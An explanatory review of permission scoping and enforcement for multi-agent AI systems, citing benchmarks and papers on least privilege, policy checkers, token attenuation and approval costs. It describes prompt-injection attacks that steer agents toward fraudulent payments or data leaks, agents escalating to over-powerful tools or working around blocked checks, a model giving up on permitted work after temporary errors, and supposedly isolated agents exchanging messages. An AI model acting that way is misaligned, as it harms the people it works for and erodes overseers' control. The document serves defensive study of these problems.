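| Managing model | *SMS* | *TCR* | *WPP* | *TPP* | *ROC* | *MCA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.0 | 74.4 | 49.2 | 76.4 | 98.8 | 97.9 |
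| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.8 | 69.8 | 45.7 | 69.8 | 95.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.0 | 63.6 | 47.5 | 79.9 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.4 | 66.3 | 44.4 | 67.4 | 95.4 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7 | 63.2 | 40.8 | 77.3 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 | 76.4 | 97.3 | 92.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 76.8 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5 | 61.6 | 43.2 | 77.3 | 99.4 | 95.2 |
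| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 73.9 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4 | 60.9 | 40.7 | 72.5 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.9 | 56.6 | 37.9 | 79.0 | 97.7 | 95.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.3 | 34.5 | 11.7 | 22.4 | 85.8 | 57.2 |

No model reached 50 per cent on workspace-permission precision. Managers typically gave sub-agents access to about twice as many files as the sub-agents opened. Paying more for a manager made little difference to precision. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of Claude Fable 5 at about a fiftieth of the cost.

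Xiong and colleagues conclude that granting permissions is the bottleneck in managing sub-agents. This is right for the four management components, since nearly every model did well on read-only tools and modality, but it is less clear for the overall score. Claude Fable 5 would have scored 74.4 with perfect management and the same number of completed rounds, and 80.6 with the same management and every round completed, so wrong answers lowered its score somewhat more than poor permissions did.

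They also report that broad grants didn't help sub-agents get answers right, because the extra files mostly went unread. Among the eleven stronger models, those with higher workspace precision tended to complete more rounds (correlation about 0.5). This fits their claim but doesn't establish it, because a more capable model could easily be better at both. A proper test would keep the manager the same and remove permissions one at a time.

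The scenarios are synthetic, and Xiong and colleagues ran each model through them only once. They acknowledge that stronger workers might compensate for a careless manager, and that weaker workers might force a careful manager to grant more permissions. Claude Fable 5's result includes responses from Claude Opus 4.8, which handled the requests that Fable 5's safety filters declined.

### Used, granted and needed

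Workspace-permission precision measures how much of its access a sub-agent used, not how much it needed. Suppose a sub-agent needs four files and can open ten. If it opens only the four, its precision is 40 per cent. If it opens all ten, its precision is 100 per cent, even though it had the same permissions and read six files it didn't need. A manager could improve its score by telling every sub-agent to open every file it can access.

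The metric also ignores missing permissions. A sub-agent that needs four files but can open only three will score 100 per cent if it opens those three. In ClawArena-Team, only the completion rate can reveal this mistake, and only if the missing file changes the answer.

Let *G* be the permissions granted and *N* the permissions needed. Two ratios then capture the two kinds of error:

precision = |*G* ∩ *N*| / |*G*|

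recall = |*G* ∩ *N*| / |*N*|

Each unnecessary permission lowers precision, and each missing one lowers recall. Granting every permission gives perfect recall but usually poor precision. Precision is perfect if the only permission granted is a useful one, but the sub-agent may then be unable to do its job.

ClawArena-Team counts a sub-agent's attempts to reach files outside its scope, which gives a rough hint about missing permissions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had nearly the same workspace precision, at 47.5 and 46.3 per cent, but GPT-5.5's sub-agents made an average of 0.48 forbidden attempts each, while DeepSeek's made 5.78. DeepSeek may have left out files that its sub-agents needed, or its briefs may have been too loose to keep them on task, but the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

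Measuring both errors requires deciding which permissions each task needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does this for AuthBench, 120 command-line tasks with permission labels that people reviewed. (The PAuth evaluation uses a different benchmark with the same name.) A model receives the task and a view of the environment, then writes a policy stating which files an agent may read, write or execute. Programs test whether an agent working under that policy can finish the task and whether an attack succeeds.

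Yan and colleagues found that frontier models often omitted permissions the task required and, at the same time, granted unused or sensitive ones. More caution can't fix this, because a more cautious model would withhold more of the required permissions along with the excess ones.

More reasoning at the time of the decision didn't fix the problem either. Each model made its usual mistake more consistently, either granting too much and exposing sensitive files or granting too little and breaking the task. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single pass, so they split the work into two stages. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists every permission it might require. It then checks whether each one is justified and whether it is sensitive. This raised success on tasks involving sensitive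 files by up to 15.8 per cent for models that had been too restrictive, and it reduced the success rate of attacks for every model.

Even a careful human label may not be the only right answer, because a task can have several minimal sets of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Xu counted one grant as smaller than another only if the larger grant allowed every operation the smaller one did. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, 29.8 to 33.3 per cent of tasks had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2 per cent on Google's services. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the rates may differ for the work companies actually give to agents.

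In one of Xu's examples, the task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One permission that is enough for this covers 286 operations in 10 services but also allows changes to BigQuery data. Another covers 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. The better choice depends on whether a company worries more about data being changed or leaked, so it can't be determined by a single precision score.

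Permissions with the same privilege level can differ greatly in how much access they give. For example, one Microsoft task can use either a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which a service accepts requests) or one that reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at level 4, its highest.

Xu also gave six frontier models lists of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger. Across 1,708 decisions, the models chose a minimal grant 99.0 per cent of the time. In 22.1 per cent of the decisions, however, another grant on the list matched or beat their choice on all four numerical measures of risk, which included the number of services a grant reaches. The 99 per cent still contrasts sharply with the results of ClawArena-Team and AuthBench, where models had to write the scope themselves. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but models may find it easier to recognise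 a small grant on a list than to work out what a subtask will require.

### Learning scopes from written procedures

A model trained on records of successful runs learns which files sub-agents opened, including any they didn't need. *From Procedures to Permissions* proposes Agent Skills as a source of better examples. These are packages of instructions and supporting files for a particular kind of work. A skill describes the steps of a job, and each step indicates which tools and files it requires.

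The training method has four stages. First, the model GLM-5.2 reads a skill and invents a concrete task, the files for it and a step-by-step procedure. A teacher agent with access to the procedure then performs the task, starting sub-agents and giving each an explicit scope. Next, a judge model rejects faulty runs. Finally, a smaller model trains on the remaining runs with the procedure removed, so it has to learn to infer the scopes from the task alone.

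The researchers generated 4,413 runs and kept 2,871. Training raised the workspace-permission precision of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, from 35.4 to 59.5 per cent on ClawArena-Team. Its tool-permission precision rose from 59.9 to 73.3 per cent, and its completion rose from 45.0 to 56.6 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter model also improved, with workspace precision rising from 21.7 to 43.9 per cent and completion from 38.8 to 45.0 per cent. The larger model exceeds Claude Fable 5's workspace precision of 49.2 per cent by 10.3 percentage points but completes far fewer rounds.

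In one scenario, the manager has to decide whether satellite images support a reported change to a land boundary. Before training, the manager gave its image analyst the whole imagery directory and three tools for reading and searching. After training, it gave the analyst only the two images, a metadata file and the read tool. It likewise narrowed the scopes of the survey and legal analysts, and it completed all five rounds, compared with four before training.

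Training on other agent data didn't have this effect. The comparison used the same number of examples from Chain-of-Agents, a dataset about collaboration between agents. The 35B model completed slightly more rounds than before (48.1 per cent), but its workspace precision fell to 22.4 per cent, so it evidently got better at delegating work while getting worse at limiting access.

The written procedures seem to account for most of the improvement in scopes. When the teacher worked without them, the trained model still completed 53.5 per cent of rounds, a gain of 8.5 points over the untrained model, compared with 11.6 when the teacher had the procedures. But its workspace precision was only 38.3 per cent, a gain of 2.9 points. In another experiment, removing the scopes from the training examples lowered both completion and precision below their original levels. This is weaker evidence that scopes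 help, because the altered examples taught the model to start sub-agents without specifying scopes.

The judge is a weak point because GLM-5.2 both designed the tasks and judged the runs. To check its decisions, the researchers gave 100 runs to GPT-6 Sol, which reached the same decision in 91 cases. If both models accepted about 65 per cent of runs at random, they would agree on roughly 55, so the agreement is substantial. This shows that the two models apply similar standards, but they could make the same mistakes, and the comparison included no human judgements.

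The judge also didn't receive the written procedure. Its four criteria were whether the run completed the task, stayed within the scopes, used the skill properly and looked like natural work. A run could meet all four with a scope that was too wide. How narrow the scopes are therefore depends largely on the procedure, which a model also wrote.

The evaluation has the same weakness as ClawArena-Team's metric because it measures the share of granted files that sub-agents opened. Completion rose, so the model probably did not just withhold more files and break more tasks. But without labels for what each subtask needed, the evaluation cannot show how much of the gain from 35.4 to 59.5 per cent came from judging those needs better.

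### A separate model that grants permissions

Noyan gives the agent no part in choosing its permissions. Before work begins, a separate classifier reads the task description and predicts which of the 15 permissions the task requires. A fixed limit for each department removes any permission outside the department's role, and a few rules then break up dangerous combinations. The agent receives only the permissions that remain.

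The test used 600 invented requests to a fictional company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the minimum permissions it needed. Noyan trained a classifier, the small language model RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also gave each of the 15 permissions a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31. The department limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of this weight, and adding the classifier raised that to 84.4 per cent.

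This comparison strongly suggests that a task is a much better guide to permissions than a role is. However, the figure of 84.4 per cent overstates how well the system performs. It is measured against an agent with every permission in the company, and removing a necessary permission raises the score as much as removing an unnecessary one. A system that granted nothing would score 100 per cent. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission from 23 per cent of tasks.

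Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use: fewer than 10 per cent of tasks should lack a permission they need, and average precision should be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. The recommended version of the classifier had a precision of 0.915, but 21 per cent of tasks lacked a needed permission even before the department limits applied. Replacing its decision about external email with a fixed list of approved cases raised precision to 0.940 and reduced the share of tasks lacking a permission to 18 per cent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, that share was only 11 per cent at one setting, but 42 per cent of tasks received unnecessary permissions.

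The rules about combinations of permissions follow reasoning similar to that behind the invoice system. One rule removes an agent's access to the web if the agent can also read the company database, except in the department whose work requires both. Applying the rules after the classifier made no measurable difference, because the classifier had already avoided the forbidden combinations. When applied to the department limits without the classifier, the rules removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the risk in three departments but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, which the rules had removed because the role also included the other.

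A small classifier takes little compute to run, and the agent can't influence its decisions during the task. But Noyan assumes the task description can be trusted, and acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker has altered it. A sub-agent's task description comes from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator has read a hostile email, it might write a description that seems to justify access to payments, so a classifier for sub-agents would also need the user's original request.

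### A scope for the order checker

Suppose the company's database holds 200 orders with ten fields each, or 2,000 values. To carry out its brief, the checker needs six fields from each of the 39 open orders, or 234 values.

| Data in the scope | Values granted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders, all fields | 2,000 | 11.7% | 100% |
| Open orders, all fields | 390 | 60.0% | 100% |
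| Open orders, the six fields | 234 | 100% | 100% |
| Open orders, five fields without hold status | 195 | 100% | 83.3% |

With the narrowest scope, the checker can't see 39 of the 234 values, including the only one that would change a payment today, the hold on invoice 23's supplier. This scope would still get full marks on ClawArena-Team's four management components if the checker had only a read tool, used it and opened everything it could. Recall also makes the loss look modest, because it weights all 234 values equally.

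The widest scope would let the checker do its job, but at some risk. If it included an editing tool that the checker never used, tool precision would be 50 per cent and read-only compliance would be zero. If each value counted as a file and the checker opened only the 234 it needed, the management average would be (0.50 + 0 + 0.117 + 1) / 4, or about 40 per cent. Removing the editing tool would protect the order records from the checker's mistakes, while hiding the old orders would mainly protect the company's data from disclosure.

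For this job, a developer can fix the read tool and the six fields in advance, and an ordinary database query can select the open orders each morning, so no model needs to choose the scope. The results from AuthBench and ClawArena-Team are a good reason to set the scope this way whenever the work is predictable, and to have the orchestrator choose it only for subtasks that nobody could list beforehand.

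The developer can still forget the hold field, and the error may be hard to notice. A checker that can't open a record at all will usually report a failure, but one that lacks access only to the hold field may return 39 entries that look complete, with "none" under hold status. The brief should therefore tell the checker to write "not available" for any field outside its scope, so that the merger doesn't treat a supplier as in good standing when its hold status was never checked.

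## How permissions are enforced, delegated and extended

The order checker is limited to one read tool and six fields, but this limit has no effect unless software refuses every other request. The protection depends on where that software runs and which details of a request it examines.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose the merger's list includes an ordinary invoice for €1,250.00. The payment drafter's model outputs a call such as `create_draft(invoice=5, amount=1250.00, account=A)`. At this point the call is only text, so nothing has changed in the payment system.

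The program that runs the agent now decides whether to carry out the call. Some agent toolkits let developers intervene in this decision. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a permission system for coding agents built on the open-source toolkit Pi. Pi raises an event before it runs each tool call. If CapScope's handler returns `block: true`, Pi cancels the call and sends the model a reason.

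To reach that answer, a handler compares the call with a policy. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, designed for payments and similar actions, asks four questions in order:

1. Does the policy list this tool?
2. Do restricted arguments, such as the account, have permitted values?
3. If the call involves money, is the amount a finite number between zero and the ceiling?
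4. If the call could do harm when repeated, does it come with an idempotency key (a label that identifies a repeat of the same action)?

ScopeGate refuses a call if it fails any of these tests or if the check itself produces an error. The word "finite" is there because an early prototype refused only amounts greater than the ceiling. It let through NaN, the value computers use for an undefined number, because NaN is not greater than anything.

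If the call passes, a proxy (a program that relays requests to an outside service) attaches the credential that the payment system expects. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the agent holds only a session token. The checker looks up the permissions behind that token and, if they cover the call, forwards it with the user's real credentials. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy those credentials or use them to get around the check. Noyan likewise argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however sophisticated its reasoning.

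The payment system then applies its own rules. If the drafter's credential lets it create drafts but not release them, the drafter can't move money even if the policy contains a mistake.

These controls apply only to calls that pass through the checker. If the drafter could run shell commands, it might find a credential in a file or contact the payment system directly. A sandbox blocks these routes by limiting which files a process can open and which network addresses it can reach. Ideally, the drafter can reach only the proxy. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe another system for checking tool calls and acknowledge that its proxy version can't protect tools built into the agent, because calls to them never reach the proxy. Isolation between agents also has to be verified. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly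 isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The last step is to write a log entry. A useful entry records which sub-agent made the call, who started that sub-agent, the arguments, the decision and the rule behind it. The log should include refusals too, because a reader sub-agent that suddenly tries to create payments has probably read a hostile email. Each sub-agent needs its own identity. Shared identities make the log much less useful, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, where every malicious action looked like the work of a trusted agent. Microsoft (2026) also warns that an agent without a managed identity and suitable access controls can read or change data beyond its intended permissions.

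### Why an instruction does not enforce anything

The company could instead write "Pay only accounts that appear in the order records" in the drafter's prompt. The model would probably comply most of the time, but the instruction only makes some calls more likely and others less likely. No software checks the resulting call against it. If hostile text reaches the model's context, the attacker can keep rewording it until the model follows it. A policy check examines only the resulting call, not the hostile text.

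Rewording an injection can make a model much more likely to attempt a forbidden action. Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude injection with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3 per cent of 46 trials with the crude version and in all 46 with the task-like version. In a separate test of the task-like version on 27 models, the average attempt rate was 60.3 per cent for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9 per cent for the 15 flagship models. One researcher wrote all the attacks, so the rates may not hold for others, but even the flagship average is far too high for an agent that can pay people.

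### Tool lists and argument checks

Many systems enforce a list of tools but let the model choose the arguments. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of two general agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. By default, all three limit which tools or actions an agent can use. None has a default check that decides whether the values in a call are permitted and refuses the call if in doubt, though developers can add one.

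To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic passed LangChain a prepared call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system because the tool existed and the account number had the right format. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on its list of verified accounts.

Claude Code's tool lists for sub-agents leave the same gap. Such a list would deny the invoice reader the payment tool, but it would not by itself stop the drafter from paying the new account in invoice 17. In Codex, the inherited sandbox doesn't separate the reader from the drafter at all.

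For the invoices, the company could check each draft against the bank accounts in its order records. It has to read those accounts directly from the database, because if the merger supplied the list of permitted accounts along with the payments, a fraudulent email could change both. Mellafe Zuvic therefore rules out any policy value that comes from a model's output, even indirectly.

An argument check that looks at one call at a time can miss errors that span several calls. Suppose the merger mistakenly lists €10,000 for both invoice 31 and invoice 32. Each draft goes to the right supplier, names a real invoice and stays below the ceiling, so the checker will pass both. To catch the error, it would have to track how much the company had already drafted against the order.

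### The confused deputy

A proxy that holds credentials creates a risk that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

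The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which applied to a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single object that identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

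Suppose a proxy attaches the company's payment credential to any request it receives. The invoice reader has no payment tool, but it can download invoices from links in emails, and those downloads go through the same proxy. An attacker emails a link whose address is a command to the payment system. When the reader opens the link, the proxy adds the credential, and the payment system receives what looks like a valid request from the company. The reader can therefore make payments through the proxy, even though its tool list hasn't changed.

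The proxy should therefore identify which sub-agent sent each request and attach only a credential that this sub-agent may use, which is the purpose of MiniScope's session tokens. This keeps the proxy from being a confused deputy, but the drafter can still be one, because it has a legitimate payment tool and takes its values from the merger. Following Hardy, the company could issue a capability for each invoice that permits one draft, to one account, for one amount, but this helps only if the account number comes from a trusted record.

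In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They relate this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted actions. In the invoice system, it can, even when every credential is valid.

### Passing permissions down a chain

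When one agent starts another, the new agent's scope should satisfy

*S*(child) ⊆ *S*(parent) ∩ *N*(subtask)

where *N* is the set of permissions the subtask needs. Without the limit from the parent, an agent could gain authority by starting a helper with more access than its own. Without the limit from the subtask, every helper could receive everything its parent has. Software can test the first limit exactly by comparing two sets. The second depends on someone's estimate of *N*, with all the errors that models make when they choose scopes.

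If the rule were applied literally, the invoice orchestrator's scope would have to include the mailbox, the order records and the payment tool, because it starts a reader, a checker and a drafter. The orchestrator would then be the kind of agent with broad access that the company wanted to avoid.

CapScope avoids this by separating the permissions an orchestrator can pass on from those it can use. Before the work starts, a model predicts which permissions the task requires. The host program uses the prediction to set a ceiling for the whole task, from which sub-agents can derive their permissions, and a separate set of operational permissions for the orchestrator itself. The invoice orchestrator could therefore have a ceiling that includes draft payments without having a payment tool. The model makes its prediction before seeing any files or tool output, so hostile text in them can't raise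 the ceiling. When an agent later delegates, it specifies the sub-agent's role, its subtask and the requested permissions in the call.

Tokens can carry these limits from one agent to the next. In OAuth token exchange, an agent presents its token to an authorisation server and requests another for a particular service and purpose. The server can issue a token that has fewer permissions and expires sooner, and can record in it which agent is acting for whom. The standard leaves the decision to the server's policy, so the new token is guaranteed to be narrower only if that policy requires it.

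With capability attenuation, the holder narrows the token without contacting a server. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do this with a keyed one-way function, HMAC. Suppose the order database has a secret key *k*, and the order checker wants to give a helper the 12 orders from foreign suppliers:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "39 open orders, six fields")

*t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "12 foreign orders, 10 minutes")

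The checker holds *t*₁ and gives the helper *t*₂ along with the text of both restrictions. The helper can add another restriction by applying HMAC again, but it can't remove one, because it would have to work backwards from *t*₂ to *t*₁. When the helper makes a request, the database recalculates the chain from *k*, confirms that the result matches the helper's token, and applies every restriction. The helper can read 72 of the checker's 234 values for ten minutes. A hijacked checker could still hand over its own token without narrowing it, but it couldn't grant more access than that token allows.

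Expiry matters because an agent may stop needing a permission it needed earlier. *CreepScope* (2026), a paper on authority that remains after an agent has used it, distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over time. A checker could approve only legitimate calls and still leave the drafter with a payment token that works long after the drafter needs it.

GitHub, which hosts code, offers access tokens with broad or narrow permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose user signs in with a classic GitHub token that has the broad `repo` permission. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. A fine-grained token could restrict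 it to reading that repository, and a GitHub App can issue tokens that are limited to specific repositories and permissions and expire after an hour.

### Policies that change during a task

A narrow token is inconvenient when an agent finds out what it needs only as it works. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the agent needs only to find that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the agent then needs more tools. But one of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, so the legitimate and malicious requests for more access both arrive in emails.

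Progent uses a language model to write the policy and ordinary software to enforce it. The policy is a list of rules, each allowing or forbidding calls to a tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the task proceeds.

Let *A*(*P*) be all the calls that policy *P* allows. A proposed policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

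*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A solver for logical formulas tests this condition. If *P*′ would allow any new call, the policy needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. Hostile text might cause the model to propose a wider policy, but the solver would still identify it as wider.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Both tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, and approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not contribute to these results. Most of the protection apparently came from the first policy, which lowered the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent without any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and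 every expansion, no attack succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent covers only tool calls, so an attack can still change the text an agent writes. For a sub-agent, that text includes the result it returns to the merger. The paper also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that policies written by hand are easy to get wrong.

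Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a system with a coordinator and six sub-agents, where it stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded without it. All seven agents shared one policy. This suited the test because they all served the same user, but it meant that a rule permitting a bank transfer applied to the web agent as well as the banking agent. Developers can give each sub-agent its own policy, which the invoice system would need, but the experiment doesn't show how well that works.

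Zhu and colleagues leave the choice of permissions to a calculation instead of a model. Their system, MiniScope, starts from the permissions that services such as Gmail already offer through OAuth, each of which allows a known set of operations. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of permissions that covers them all. If *x*ᵥ is 1 when the set includes permission *v* and 0 otherwise, the problem is to

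minimise Σ *c*ᵥ*x*ᵥ, so that at least one chosen permission allows each planned call

The cost *c*ᵥ is the number of operations that *v* allows. Choosing the smallest permission for each call separately can give a higher total cost than choosing for all the calls together. Suppose one permission allows the first call and four other operations, and another allows the second call and four more. Their total cost is 10. A third permission that allows both calls and six other operations has a cost of 8. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one permission, so there is often a choice to make. As Xu notes, the cost model settles choices between permissions that have no natural order, and Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

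MiniScope asks the user to approve any permissions that the agent doesn't already have. It then blocks calls that the agent's permissions don't cover, adding 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. When language models selected the permissions instead, the best commercial ones found the least permissive set 70 to 83 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations, although its advertised read-only functions needed only 32.

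MiniScope works at the level of whole permissions, so if the user has allowed an agent to send email, MiniScope won't stop it from sending a message to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues tested only single agents, using requests generated by a language model, and left multi-agent systems to future work.

### When a sub-agent lacks a permission

Suppose the supplier on invoice 17 really has changed banks, and the merger has put the new account on its list. The drafter tries to create the payment, but the policy check blocks it because the account isn't in the order records. The drafter could stop, which is safe but leaves any later payments undrafted. It could prepare the other drafts and return them with a note that invoice 17 is missing. Or it could ask the finance clerk for permission.

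The drafter could also look for another way to finish the job. If someone had given it a tool for editing supplier records, it could add the new account and try again, and the check would pass. It might do this without hostile intent, because its brief is to prepare every payment on the list.

An agent's response to a refusal depends partly on the refusal message. When Progent blocks a tool call, it can end the run, consult the user or return an error. By default it returns an error that gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. This helps after an injection, because the agent can drop the attacker's request and go back to the user's, but when a legitimate request falls outside the policy, the same message might encourage the agent to look for a workaround.

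*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose among tools after a failure, using 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark. In each scenario, the agent had three standard tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could complete the task. Each standard tool returned a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second. The more powerful tools always worked, and nothing prevented the agent from using them.

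The researchers ran eight models with different information. One condition added a label to each tool description, giving its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. Another told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. A control condition added response times, which had nothing to do with privilege. The results for Qwen3.5-397B show the main pattern:

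| Information given | Powerful tool before trying all standard ones | Powerful tool only after trying them all | Completed with standard tools only | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 38.8% | 18.8% | 4.0% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 36.2% | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 53.9% | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 43.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 36.4% | 51.1% | 9.6% |

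The labels halved the share of runs in which the model turned to a powerful tool too early. But most of those runs ended with a powerful tool after the model had tried each standard tool once, which was unnecessary because a second attempt would have worked. The instruction prevented this more often, probably because it told the model to retry. Combining the labels with the instruction gave the best result for five of the eight models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more scenarios safely with the instruction alone, and Llama-3.1-8B did best with neither.

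Tool failures caused most of the unnecessary escalation where the researchers could measure it. Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in 6.1 per cent of scenarios when every tool worked the first time, and in 87.7 per cent with the temporary errors. It still did so in 67.5 per cent when given both the labels and the instruction, so they cannot replace a check outside the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, tried each standard tool once in most scenarios, then stopped and reported the errors, often saying that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Without any added information, it used a powerful tool in only 7.9 per cent of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9 per cent. It should have tried again, because the services were only temporarily unavailable. Stopping would have been right if someone had denied it access. Tools can help agents distinguish the two cases by returning different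 errors, such as "not permitted, do not retry" and "unavailable, retry in one minute".

### Temporary permissions with a price

An agent that can ask for more access later can start with very little. Xu reports that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this approach. The difficulty is deciding which requests to grant. In the GitHub example, the read-only token is enough to summarize issues but not to fix a failed build, which is the user's next task.

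Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which gives each agent a small baseline of permissions and an "envelope" of others that it can borrow for a limited time. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. A ceiling forbids dangerous combinations however much budget remains. For example, an agent can't have access in the same session to untrusted content, sensitive data and a channel for changing or sending things outside.

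The cost per minute is

*s* × Σ *hw*

where *w* is the power of each borrowed permission (for instance, 1 for reading and 3 for writing) and *h* increases when an agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. With one of the three properties above it is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the software refuses the third. In the build example, the agent has already read public issues, which are untrusted, so reading the code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, and reading and writing together cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. The agent sees these prices in advance, so it has a reason to diagnose the fault before it asks for write access.

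In a simulated attack, an issue tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to one private repository per minute, and its repeated requests raise the price until it can't afford a ninth. The ceiling blocks publication even after the software has withdrawn access to the private code, because the code is still in the agent's context. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and present no measurements of real agents. Their budget limits how much access an agent can hold and for how long, but a leak may take only seconds, so the ceiling is the most important protection.

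Sub-agents share their parent's budget and history of sensitive access, so an agent cannot get a fresh allowance by starting a helper. The same rule would be a problem for the invoice company. Its reader handles untrusted emails, its checker reads confidential records, and its drafter changes the payment system. Together they have the forbidden combination of access, although no single sub-agent has all three kinds. Parkinson and colleagues would allow such work if the owner approves an exception, or if a trusted step cleans the data before a separate session receives it. They list as an open question how to share or divide budgets and histories among several agents.

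### Approvals and false denials

People have to decide on the requests that software can't settle, and their attention is limited. Claude shows the user the arguments of each call to a custom tool server and asks for approval, according to Zhu and colleagues, while Codex runs low-risk actions automatically and asks about riskier ones such as network access. Frequent prompts give people more chances to catch a mistake, but also get them used to clicking "yes". Parkinson and colleagues cite a company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it suggests that approval becomes routine.

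Better rules can reduce how often users are asked for approval. Only 6 per cent of Progent's policy updates needed approval. In MiniScope's simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18 and 60 per cent of requests required confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. These percentages have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable, and neither is based on observing real users' decisions.

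A strict policy enforced without consulting anyone blocks legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should measure false denials, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. The evidence on false denials is thin. ScopeGate refused none of ten harmless calls, but ten trials can't rule out a true false-denial rate as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

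The right balance depends on what a mistake costs. If a request is malicious with probability *p*, granting it then loses *L*, and refusing a legitimate request costs *d*, refusal is cheaper on average when

*p* > *d* / (*L* + *d*)

Suppose invoice 17 is for €8,000 and a late payment would cost the company €50. Refusing is then better if the chance of fraud is above 0.6 per cent, and after an unexpected email about a new bank account, the chance is well above that. For a request to read one more field of an order, *L* may be close to zero, and refusing would mostly waste time.

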